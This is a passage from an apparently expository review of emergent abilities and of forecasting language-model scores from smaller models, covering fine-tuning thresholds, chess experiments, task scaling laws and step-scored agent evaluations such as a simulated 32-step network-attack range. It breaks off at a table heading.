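Results on T5 also count against the idea that the training tasks fill a small model's capacity. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports fine-tuning five sizes of T5 on 8 to 1,873 tasks and testing them on MMLU, which was not among the training tasks. The smallest model's score peaked before the largest number of tasks, while the others were still improving. The paper concludes that even the second-smallest model may not have exhausted its capacity with thousands of tasks. FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model is far larger, so 40 tasks are unlikely to have filled its capacity, unless the difference in design matters a great deal.

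Two other results from the FLAN experiments fit the view that instruction tuning mainly teaches form. First, it helped little on tasks that consist of finishing a sentence or paragraph, which a base model already does. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tasks. Second, Wei, Bosma and colleagues trained models on the same tasks without the instructions, using either the inputs and outputs alone or with the dataset's name added. Both versions did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out tasks, so the difference came from the instructions rather than from practice in the tasks.

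### Training on the test task

The most direct test is to fine-tune models on the task whose curve jumps. Snell, Wallace and colleagues did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), using the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. They used checkpoints from throughout the training run of about 1 trillion tokens, and four benchmarks: MMLU, the GSM8K word problems, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is acceptable English.

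With a few solved examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or very near the floor on all four tests throughout training, while the two larger models rose above it. The jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained when the researchers used a continuous score based on the model's probabilities.

They then fine-tuned the checkpoints on each task and tested them on different questions. The curves were still flat at first and then rose, but the rise began at weaker models. Models with the same pre-training loss still got about the same result, regardless of size. With more fine-tuning examples, the rise began at even weaker models.

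The checkpoints give a rough estimate of how far fine-tuning moved the threshold. After fine-tuning on all the CommonsenseQA training questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored well above the floor with only 42 billion tokens of pre-training. With a prompt alone, it was still at the floor after 1 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning reduced the pre-training text needed by at least about 24-fold. On CoLA, the threshold moved to before the earliest checkpoint, at 10 billion tokens, a reduction of at least 100-fold. The threshold moved less on MMLU, where the fine-tuned curve was still flat over part of the same range of checkpoints.

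The threshold moved furthest on CoLA, where Hu and Levy's results on grammar give the best reason to think that small models already had the skill. Fine-tuning could teach a model to report what it already knew. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, which a short course of fine-tuning cannot supply, since even a thousand questions would average only 18 per subject. If the letter format had been the only obstacle on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU, their thresholds should have moved to about the same place. The tasks also had different amounts of fine-tuning data, which could explain some of the differences between them.

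On MMLU, Snell and colleagues also compared several ways of teaching the models:

| Method | What changes | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt instead of none | Only the prompt | None to speak of |
| Prefix tuning | A learned sequence of eight vectors that precedes the prompt | Effectively none |
| LoRA, rank 1 | A very simple adjustment to the model's parameters | About the same as full fine-tuning |
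| Full fine-tuning | All parameters | Moves to weaker models |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a restricted adjustment to its parameter matrices. At rank 1, the adjustment to a matrix is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so adjusting a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix, which has 9 million entries, takes only 6,000 new numbers. A small model seems unlikely to learn much law or chemistry from a few questions this way. However, a simple adjustment could strengthen an existing mechanism, such as the one Wiegreffe and colleagues found for turning an answer into a letter.

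The first two rows of the table make the format explanation harder to test with prompts. Prefix tuning improved the models already above the threshold but not those below it. If the weaker models failed because of the letter format, then five examples and eight trained vectors were not enough to teach it, and a flat few-shot curve is poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge. The researchers add that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might have more effect, and that training became unstable when they tried larger prefixes.

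Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning moves the threshold by bringing out abilities the model already has or by speeding up a change that more pre-training would have caused anyway.

### The law for the threshold

To describe the shift, the researchers fitted a curve with a sharp corner. For a model with pre-training loss L,

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the floor, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. A higher E means that weaker models can do the task. They then let E depend on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

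E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from fitting the results of many fine-tuning runs. Suppose that k is 0.02, α is 1.5 and C is 1.8, with natural logarithms:

| Fine-tuning examples (D) | Loss at which the rise begins (E) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 2.36 |

If the examples taught only the format, their benefit should level off once the model had learned it. In the prompts that Min and colleagues tested, scores barely rose after eight examples. The threshold that Snell and colleagues measured kept shifting as they added data, though by less and less, which suggests that the later examples also taught some of the skill. This evidence is not conclusive, because learning a format through fine-tuning may take more examples than learning it from a prompt.

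Their main use for the law is prediction. They fitted it to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which untuned models should begin to do the task, which they compared with the results of the larger models:

| Task | Predicted loss | Observed loss | How far ahead, in training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
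| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

The last column compares the training computation of the weakest set of models that still gave a good prediction with that of the first model to pass the threshold. The researchers counted a prediction as good if it was within 0.1 of the observed loss. This margin is fairly generous, since a 0.1 difference in loss separates the 13-billion-parameter and 34-billion-parameter models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family.

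The predictions also depend on having enough fine-tuning runs. The researchers drew two random samples of examples for each amount of data. When they fitted the law to the first sample alone, the predictions missed the 0.1 margin on three of the four tasks, and the CommonsenseQA prediction was off by more than 1.5. On the GSM8K word problems, three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were slightly past the threshold, with scores below 3%. A model that always gives the most common answer in the training set gets 2.6%, so nobody would have noticed this without the larger models.

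They also tried a much harder test, APPS, which asks for working computer programs. LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of the problems. Fine-tuning again moved the threshold towards weaker models. For untuned models, the law predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion under another way of estimating the uncertainty. Nobody can check the prediction, since Meta did not train a larger LLaMA 2.

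### Legal moves and winning moves in chess

Chess lets researchers track the form and quality of an answer separately as fine-tuning data grows. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, gave models a list of the pieces on a board and their squares, and asked for White's next move in standard chess notation. None of the ten pre-trained models he first tried, which had between 28 million and 8 billion parameters, gave a legal move on any of 1,000 boards.

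He then fine-tuned two of the smallest, with 28 and 125 million parameters, on between 1,000 and 1 million examples of a board and the move that a player made. The test consisted of 1,000 problems in which White can give check or checkmate in one move. These are the results for the 125-million-parameter model, with a last column worked out from the other two:

| Fine-tuning examples | Legal moves | Legal moves that give check or mate | Share of legal moves that give check or mate |
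|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 1% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 10% | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 12% | 20% |

This is the same split as the format-times-answer formula, with legality in place of format. Between 10,000 and 1 million examples, the share of solved problems doubled. Almost all of the gain came from the rise in legal moves, because legal moves were hardly more likely to be correct. The first row is less certain because its 1% of problems solved is a rounded figure, so the true share of legal moves that were correct could be from about 3% to 9%.

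A second experiment supports this reading. Fauber let the model trained on 1 million examples try up to 100 times to produce a legal move, sampling with more randomness. More than 99% of its moves were then legal, and 24% of all moves gave check or mate. If the share of legal moves that gave check or mate had stayed at 20%, the score would still have risen to about 20%. So most of the improvement came from removing illegal moves, and Fauber concludes that the model had some knowledge that it did not show when it had only one attempt.

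A legal move needs more than the right format, however. "Rg9" is invalid notation because the board has only eight rows. "Rg3" is valid notation but illegal if another piece blocks the rook. Producing legal moves therefore takes some knowledge of the rules, and fine-tuning must have taught much of that. A random legal move also sometimes gives check. If three of 40 legal moves gave check, a player who chose at random would succeed 7.5% of the time, about the share in the first row.

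Fauber also reports that the model almost always gave legal moves on ordinary boards after training on 1 million examples. This is weaker evidence that the model learned the rules than it seems. The dataset of 10 million examples contained only about 80,000 distinct board-move pairs, each occurring 125 times on average, so almost all the ordinary test boards must also have been in the fine-tuning data. On problems with a check or mate in one move, which come from a separate book, the share of legal moves reached only 60%.

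### Lessons in form without the skill

Fine-tuning can teach a skill. In the 2022 list by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add 4- and 5-digit numbers from examples in a prompt. The list also includes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of 8-digit sums. Writing the steps began to help at 40 million parameters, more than 4,000 times fewer. This fine-tuning taught more than format, because the training examples showed the models how to add.

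The shift on GSM8K raises the same doubt. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the models on full worked solutions, each ending in a number. A model might have learned from these where to put the number, how to set out a calculation, or which operation a certain kind of problem calls for. The last is a large part of the skill the test measures.

One control is to teach the format with wrong answers. Min and colleagues did this in prompts, and performance fell only slightly, which suggests that correct answers contribute little there. They also describe experiments by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh on prompts with written reasoning. Wrong equations in the solved examples did less harm than one might expect, but reasoning taken from a different problem hurt performance a lot. A model can apparently learn the form of a solution from a faulty example, as long as the reasoning addresses that example's problem.

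Wrong answers work less well as a control in fine-tuning. If researchers fine-tuned a small model on MMLU questions with random letters as answers, its best prediction would be to give each of the four letters a probability of 25%, so with enough training it would learn to ignore the options. It would then score at chance even if it knew the correct answers, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that format had not been the obstacle.

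A better control would be to fine-tune small models on questions that require no knowledge, such as the colour questions of Wiegreffe and colleagues, and then test them on MMLU. If the letter format was the main obstacle for a model such as Pythia-6.7B, its letter score should rise from chance to near its completion score. If the score stayed at chance even though the model had learned to answer the colour questions by letter, the more likely cause would be a lack of knowledge or some other difficulty with MMLU questions.

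FLAN's held-out tasks are a broader version of this control, since the model practised the form of a reply on other material. They are less precise because that practice could also improve skills other than formatting. For example, training on reading comprehension may make a model better at reading in general, which would help it on many other tests.

Another check is to measure the skill in an easier format before and after training, as Robinson and colleagues did when they compared GPT-3 with its instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning on MMLU questions probably taught knowledge if it raised the letter and completion scores equally, and the format if it raised only the letter score.

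Neither Snell and colleagues nor Fauber trained a model on wrong or unrelated answers. The comparison of rank-1 and full fine-tuning limits how complicated the change made by fine-tuning can be, but a simple change could strengthen a skill as well as a format. Fauber removed the sentence in his training examples that told the model it was a grandmaster and that its goal was checkmate. The results were essentially the same, so the model had learned from the moves to aim for mate. This control tested only the instruction, so it doesn't show how much the moves taught the model about notation, the rules and good play.

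A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen legal moves would see correct notation and could work out the rules, but it would not learn which moves are strong. Comparing it with a model trained on real games would therefore separate good play from knowledge of the notation and rules. If both models gave check or mate equally often, the real games would have taught little beyond how to make a legal move.

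## Predicting a large model's score from smaller ones

In 2023 Jason Wei suggested, partly as a challenge, that the loss of small models might predict a large model's test score. He wrote in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth substitute score could predict exact-match or multiple-choice results. Falling loss in small models might suggest that a jump in score would come eventually, but nobody had shown how precisely it could be used to predict when. Several groups have since tried to make such predictions, using different methods for multiple-choice tests and written answers.

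### From scale to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, made such forecasts for multiple-choice tests in two steps. Their first step predicts the task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer's text divided by its length in bytes:

loss(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no increase in either can remove. The second step converts loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

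accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k × (loss − L₀))) + b

When a is negative, accuracy is near chance at high loss and approaches 100% as the loss falls. The other letters in both formulas are constants that the researchers fit to the results of small models.

An invented example shows the two steps, leaving out the training tokens. Let the loss be 0.5 plus a part that halves with every eightfold increase in parameters, and let accuracy be 1 − 0.75 / (1 + exp(−6 × (loss − 0.7))):

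| Parameters | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 1.30 | 27% |
| 0.4 billion | 1.13 | 30% |
| 0.8 billion | 1.00 | 35% |
| 1.6 billion | 0.90 | 42% |
| 12.8 billion (forecast) | 0.70 | 62.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the loss. If the largest model's true loss were 0.75 instead of 0.70, its accuracy would be 57%, and at 0.65 it would be 68%. The second step also works only if the small models are good enough. The scores in the first two rows are barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and S-shaped curves that predict very different scores for larger models would fit those two rows alone about equally well.

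### A ladder of sixteen small models

Bhagia and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on four amounts of text. They call these 16 models a ladder. The targets were two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the computation used for the two targets. The researchers fitted the second step on about 1,400 of the ladder's checkpoints.

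The table gives the errors in percentage points. The two accuracy columns are approximate, because they are worked out from the published errors and checkpoint statistics:

| Test | Best ladder model | 7B target | Error for 7B | Error for 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36% | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 77% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 64% | 82% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 52% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
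| CommonsenseQA | 64% | 73% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 38% | 49% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 70% | 85% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40% | 62% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The MMLU forecast is the most impressive because it predicted a rise of about 13 points to within a point. The PIQA error is just as small but less impressive, since the 7B target scored only slightly higher than the best ladder model. On the two ARC tests, the forecasts for the 7B target were too low by about half of the rise. So by the end of 2024 Wei had an answer for some multiple-choice tests, but no reliable method for a new one.

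Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict which forecasts would fail. They measured how much the loss of the best ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints, and found that this correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step. That correlation depends heavily on WinoGrande, a noisy test they had left out of the main forecasts. Without it, the correlation calculated from their published figures is about 0.33. The correlation with the error of the whole forecast is only about 0.32, partly because the errors of the two steps can cancel. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was off by 11.7%, but the predicted accuracy by only 4.2%.

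They also tried replacing the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text. This cut the error on ARC-Challenge for the 7B target from 10.4 points to 0.9, but raised it on HellaSwag from 1.2 to 3.7. A forecaster has to choose between the two losses before the large model exists. Using a single formula to predict accuracy directly from model size and training tokens, without any loss, worked badly, with an average error of more than 30 points.

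Training the same ladder took 0.45% of the computation used to train a third target, which had 32 billion parameters. Errors were larger overall, but the forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa were still within 3 points.

### Why the ladder needs the completion format

All these forecasts are for the completion format. In the letter format, models as small as those on the ladder often score at chance, so there is no trend for the second step to fit.

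Bhagia and colleagues plot the targets' letter scores during training, which shows what the ladder misses. The scores stayed at chance, climbed quickly and then grew steadily. The quick climb came at about the same point on every test, around step 70,000 for the 7B model and step 20,000 for the 13B model. New knowledge is unlikely to raise scores on different subjects all at once, so this is further evidence that the models were learning to answer with letters.

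Multiplying by the number of tokens per step puts those points at about 290 billion tokens for the smaller model and 170 billion for the larger. The larger model uses more computation per token, and by the usual estimate (six times parameters times tokens), both had used nearly the same amount when the climb came, 1.2 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²² operations. With only two models, this may be a coincidence. The longest ladder run used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, a sixth as much, so if the match is real, every ladder run ended before the threshold for learning letters.

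The researchers could still predict the targets' final letter scores on MMLU to within 0.4 points. But they fitted the second step to checkpoints of the targets taken after the jump in scores, which required about half of the 7B model's training and a quarter of the 13B model's. A developer could use this method to estimate a run's final score, but not to predict the jump.

### The probabilities of the wrong options

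Even in the completion format, the loss on the correct answer does not determine accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give an example. A model puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct option of a four-option question. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the other three, each gets 0.2 and the model is right. If it puts all 0.6 on one of them, the model is wrong, although its loss on the correct answer is the same.

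They measured the effect in five open model families on a dozen tests. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training computation. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, as a multiple-choice score does, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. The correlations were weaker still with accuracy as the score.

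The Brier score did not restore predictability, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* had shown in 2023 that the Brier score smoothed LaMDA's jumps, but a smooth score can still be hard to predict. This 2024 finding is an important correction to the earlier paper, and it comes from the same three researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, working with six others.

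The ladder seems to conflict with this, since it successfully predicted MMLU accuracy using only the correct answer's loss. One difference is that the ladder predicts an average over 14,042 questions from models of a single design trained on the same mix of text. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts among wrong options do not simply average out, because accuracy responds to them unevenly. They also found, however, that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together. If they do so in the same way throughout a model family, the average loss can predict accuracy well within that family but poorly outside it.

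Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that compares the correct option with the wrong ones. It reduced the average error of the second step, which predicts accuracy from loss, from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the complete forecast for MMLU became much worse, missing by 9.0 points for the 7B target and 10.4 for the 13B target. The new loss varies within a very narrow range, so a tiny error in the first step becomes a large one in the second. On PIQA, which has two options, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy.

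### Repeated sampling for rare successes

Small models usually score zero on tests with written answers. A longer test or more attempts at each question would reveal a low success rate. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model try each question until it succeeds once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimate the success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts, which can detect rates as low as about one in 100,000.

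Their scaling law is the exact-match formula from the arithmetic experiments in another form:

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

The constant c covers the whole answer, so it is larger for long answers. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line. Scores from two small models are enough to draw it, and scores from more models can be used to check that it is straight.

Suppose that all questions are equally hard, that a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and that one with 1 billion succeeds once in 100:

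| Parameters | −ln(success rate) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10 billion (forecast) | 2.30 | 10% |
| 100 billion (forecast) | 1.15 | 32% |

The middle column halves with each tenfold increase in size, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the success rate. On an ordinary test of 100 questions with one attempt each, the smallest model would score zero 99% of the time and the next smallest 37% of the time, so their scores would not be enough to draw the line. With 1,000 attempts per question, the two models would succeed about 10 and 1,000 times respectively. Ten successes have a typical error of about three, which would keep the forecast for 100 billion parameters between 29% and 35%.

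Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and general text. They predicted the results of the largest model in each series, with 2.4 billion parameters, from the smaller ones, which had 0.03 to 1.5 billion. HumanEval asks for working code, and the other two tests are from BIG-bench. They fitted the law once to the average over all questions and once to each question separately:

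| Test | Measured | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The 0.05% deviation reported in the paper's abstract is the result in the first row. On Emoji Movie, which researchers often cite as an emergent ability, the forecast by question was off by 19% of the measured value. The target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next-largest model, and it still succeeded less than 10% of the time on every test. The results support the claim that small models make measurable progress before a jump, but none of these forecasts covers a jump.

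The estimate is too high when successes are rare. If a model's true success rate is 1% and the tester stops at the first success, the estimates average 4.7%. At a true rate of 0.01%, they average about nine times the true rate. Because weaker models' rates are overestimated by a larger factor, the scaling curve looks flatter than it is. Stopping at the second success reduces the overestimate to about a factor of two.

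Hu and colleagues do not recommend the method for multiple choice, where a model guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time. A model can also be right by chance on written answers, so they removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", from Emoji Movie.

If a model finds the right answer half the time but writes it in the required format only once in 1,000 attempts, its success rate is 0.05%, assuming the two are independent. Repeated sampling can estimate this rate accurately, but it doesn't show whether format or skill keeps it low.

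### Curves that steepen

Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-bench tasks that require a model to follow unusual patterns in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the scaling law predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models had too few successes to fit a line. The evidence is limited because they used only 20 questions per task.

A forecast from small models is then too low. In the invented example, suppose the values in the middle column fell to a third, instead of a half, with every tenfold increase in parameters beyond 1 billion. The model with 100 billion parameters would succeed 60% of the time, almost double the forecast of 32%.

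The researchers first considered whether tasks with several reasoning steps could explain the acceleration. They proved that if success at each step follows the law, success at all of them together grows more slowly than the law predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits the growth. They then proposed that a model has several internal mechanisms for a task, each improving at its own rate, and that the curve steepens when a mechanism that starts out weak but improves quickly takes over. This fitted the data better, though a formula with two mechanisms has more constants to adjust, and they describe their own check of the idea as superficial. If they are right, a formula that fits small models perfectly could still mispredict a large model's score, because the large model may rely on a mechanism that the small ones barely have.

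### How close the small models have to be

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far such forecasts can reach. They used the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The score was pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Their first law uses training computation C:

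−ln(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

Even the largest Pythia model scores at chance on GSM8K in an ordinary test, but when the models had many attempts at each problem, their scores varied enough to allow a fit across five orders of magnitude of computation.

The researchers hid the largest model's results and predicted them from progressively larger sets of smaller models. For one attempt or 100, forecasts on GSM8K became reliable only once the set included a model with at least about 1/100 of the largest model's computation. For 10,000 attempts, the fraction was about 1/30. Without a model that large, the errors grew and the fitted constants were unstable.

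The smallest error for one attempt was about 10% of −ln(pass-at-k). An error of that size would put the forecast at 2.1% or 4.3% if the true success rate were 3%, and at 47% or 54% if it were 50%. Forecasts in this form are therefore least useful before the jump, when a developer would want to know whether 3% was about to become 30%.

A large k also changes what the score measures. Suppose a model that cannot do the mathematics writes plausible numbers and is right once in 1,000 attempts. Its pass-at-10,000 would be above 99.99%. The law may predict this score well, but the score is weak evidence of whether the model can solve the problem.

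Their second law, which uses parameters and tokens separately, did about as well. The third uses the probability that a model gives to a reference solution. On GSM8K, its constants were stable even when the researchers fitted it to models with 100,000 times less computation than the target, although its forecasts were no more accurate overall. On MATH, its exponent was stable over only two orders of magnitude, compared with three for the computation law. The researchers find it puzzling that the probability of one solution tracks the success rate so well when a problem has many valid solutions. The results all come from a single model family, so the stability on GSM8K may not carry over to others.

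### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of a large model's loss have become very accurate. *About Delphi* describes a family of open models that the Marin project trained to test scaling laws. Before training a model with 25 billion parameters, the team registered a forecast of its final loss. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less computation than training the model. The project forecasts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K with a two-step regression, so those forecasts also depend on the step from loss to score, which is less certain.

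Scores remain harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that the relationship between loss and transformed task scores was close to a straight line in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that task-specific losses need a fixed set of possible answers, and that it is still uncertain whether they track the performance that matters.

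Direct prediction can work when training conditions are more tightly controlled. Krajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed and found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training computation. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the accuracy of a target model with 6.7 times the training budget. Bhagia and colleagues' single formula may have failed partly because it had to cover models with very different amounts of text per parameter. However, 6.7 times is a much shorter extrapolation than the 300 times that Marin achieved for loss.

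*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network, on the grounds that no simple formula can describe tasks that improve, level off or get worse with scale. The network predicts later accuracy from the accuracies observed so far and the losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. An average over many tasks can hide large errors on the few where accuracy jumps. The method also needs earlier accuracies to extrapolate from, and if those are flat at chance, it has little to learn from except the losses.

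*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with that case by fitting accuracy as a function of training computation and the amount of outside help the model gets. Models that score zero unaided can score above zero with hints, which gives the fit nonzero scores to use. The forecast then comes from setting the help to zero and the computation to that of a larger model, much as Snell and colleagues set the number of fine-tuning examples back to the number in an ordinary prompt. In the paper's main example, a law fitted only to the unaided scores predicted too high a score for the larger model. Forecasts from flat or nearly flat curves can therefore err in either direction, since they would be too low for the accelerating tasks of Hu and colleagues.

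A hint can also show a small model how to format its answer. The gain from hints then combines help with the format and help with the problem, and the forecast at zero help assumes that both fade in the same regular way. A format that models learn abruptly, like the letters in OLMo 2, would break that assumption.

Finally, nearly all these forecasts concern base models, which developers then train further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that instruction tuning and similar methods can shift scores substantially with no change in pre-training computation. It therefore estimates an upper boundary, the score that the best models reach with a given amount of pre-training computation, instead of an expected score. That boundary is more relevant to someone worried about a dangerous capability, although a new training method could still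 move it.

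## Long agent tasks scored by completion and by steps

The forecasts above concern questions with one short answer or one worked solution. By 2026 developers were also using language models as agents, which take a long series of actions, such as running commands or filling in web forms, and see the result of each action before choosing the next. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an agent gets credit only if it finishes the whole task. The p^L formula from the arithmetic tests applies here, with L counting actions instead of tokens. Because L can be large, the completion rate can stay at zero while an agent gets better at every part of the work.

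### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most advanced models. In one of its tests, The Last Ones, a model has to attack a simulated company network in 32 sequential steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It records how many steps each run completes and whether the run reaches the end.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. Two checkpoints of equal ability would differ by three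 or more finishes out of ten about a quarter of the time, so these numbers alone are weak evidence that the newer one was better. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The step count did give earlier warning than the completion score. Until April every model had a completion score of zero, including all eight older models on AISI's chart, which go back to GPT-4o. Opus 4.6, released in February, already averaged 16 of the 32 steps. But AISI's April post reports that average alongside the first completion, so it is not a forecast, and someone who had known only the average would still have had to work out how close 16 steps was to 32.

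### If all the steps were equally hard

Suppose that an invented model completes each of the 32 steps with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that a run ends at the first failure. It finishes with probability p^32, and the average number of steps it completes is

p + p² + … + p^32 = p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

| Success per step (p) | Average steps | Full completion | Chance of no finish in 10 runs |
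|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.97 | 20.1 | 38% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% | Almost none |

Between the first two rows the average number of steps doubles, while ten runs would probably produce no finish for either model.

For Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps, the formula gives a p of about 0.953 and a completion rate of 22%. The model finished none of its ten runs, which would happen about 9% of the time at that rate. For Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps, the formula gives a completion rate of 46%, and the model finished 3 of 10 runs. Both models finished less often than the formula predicts, though ten runs each are too few to reject it.

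Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the average. In the invented model, a run can end anywhere from the first step to the last, so an average over ten runs has a sampling error of three to four steps. A six-step gap between two models could therefore be due to chance. Real runs may vary less if most end at the same few places.

### A hard step in the middle

Real steps differ in difficulty, and one hard step can dominate both scores. Let 31 of the 32 steps succeed 99.5% of the time, and let step 17 be the hard one:

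| Success at step 17 | Average steps | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.4 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 16.0 | 4% |
| 50% | 22.4 | 43% |
| 95% | 28.9 | 81% |

The success rates are made up, but the second and third rows have nearly the same averages as Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The difference between the two rows comes entirely from one step. A fiftyfold improvement at that step, from 0.1% to 5%, adds less than one step to the average. So when a model is improving at a bottleneck, its step count can stay flat and then jump, just as a completion score can.

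AISI's later results suggest that the real range has such places. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models whose parameters anyone can download, and one, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a curve can't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't sustain a long plan. If it can't sustain a long plan, the steps are not independent, because the risk of failure grows as the run goes on. Starting some runs partway along the chain, with the earlier steps done, would help to separate the two explanations.

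Knowing where a run stopped can also prevent a wrong conclusion from a score of zero. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed to complete Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the sections on ordinary computer networks and hardly attempted the industrial part, so, as AISI points out, the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

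Some runs may end only because the testers stop them. AISI let most models use up to 100 million tokens per run, and those models kept making progress up to that limit, but it stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million. The average number of steps and the completion rate therefore depend on the token budget as well as the model.

### Two scores for the same desktop work

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) has 108 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One is to submit an expense claim, which involves reading the rules, finding receipts in an email account and matching them to bank records. The first OSWorld scored each task as pass or fail. Yuan and colleagues judged that too coarse for long tasks, because an agent that did nothing useful would get the same score as one that missed only a final check.

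Tasks in the new version have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. Software compares the computer's final state with all of them, so the agent can satisfy them in any order and can miss an early one and still satisfy later ones. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied, with some weighted more than others.

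The table gives some of Yuan and colleagues' results from June 2026, with a last column worked out from the other two:

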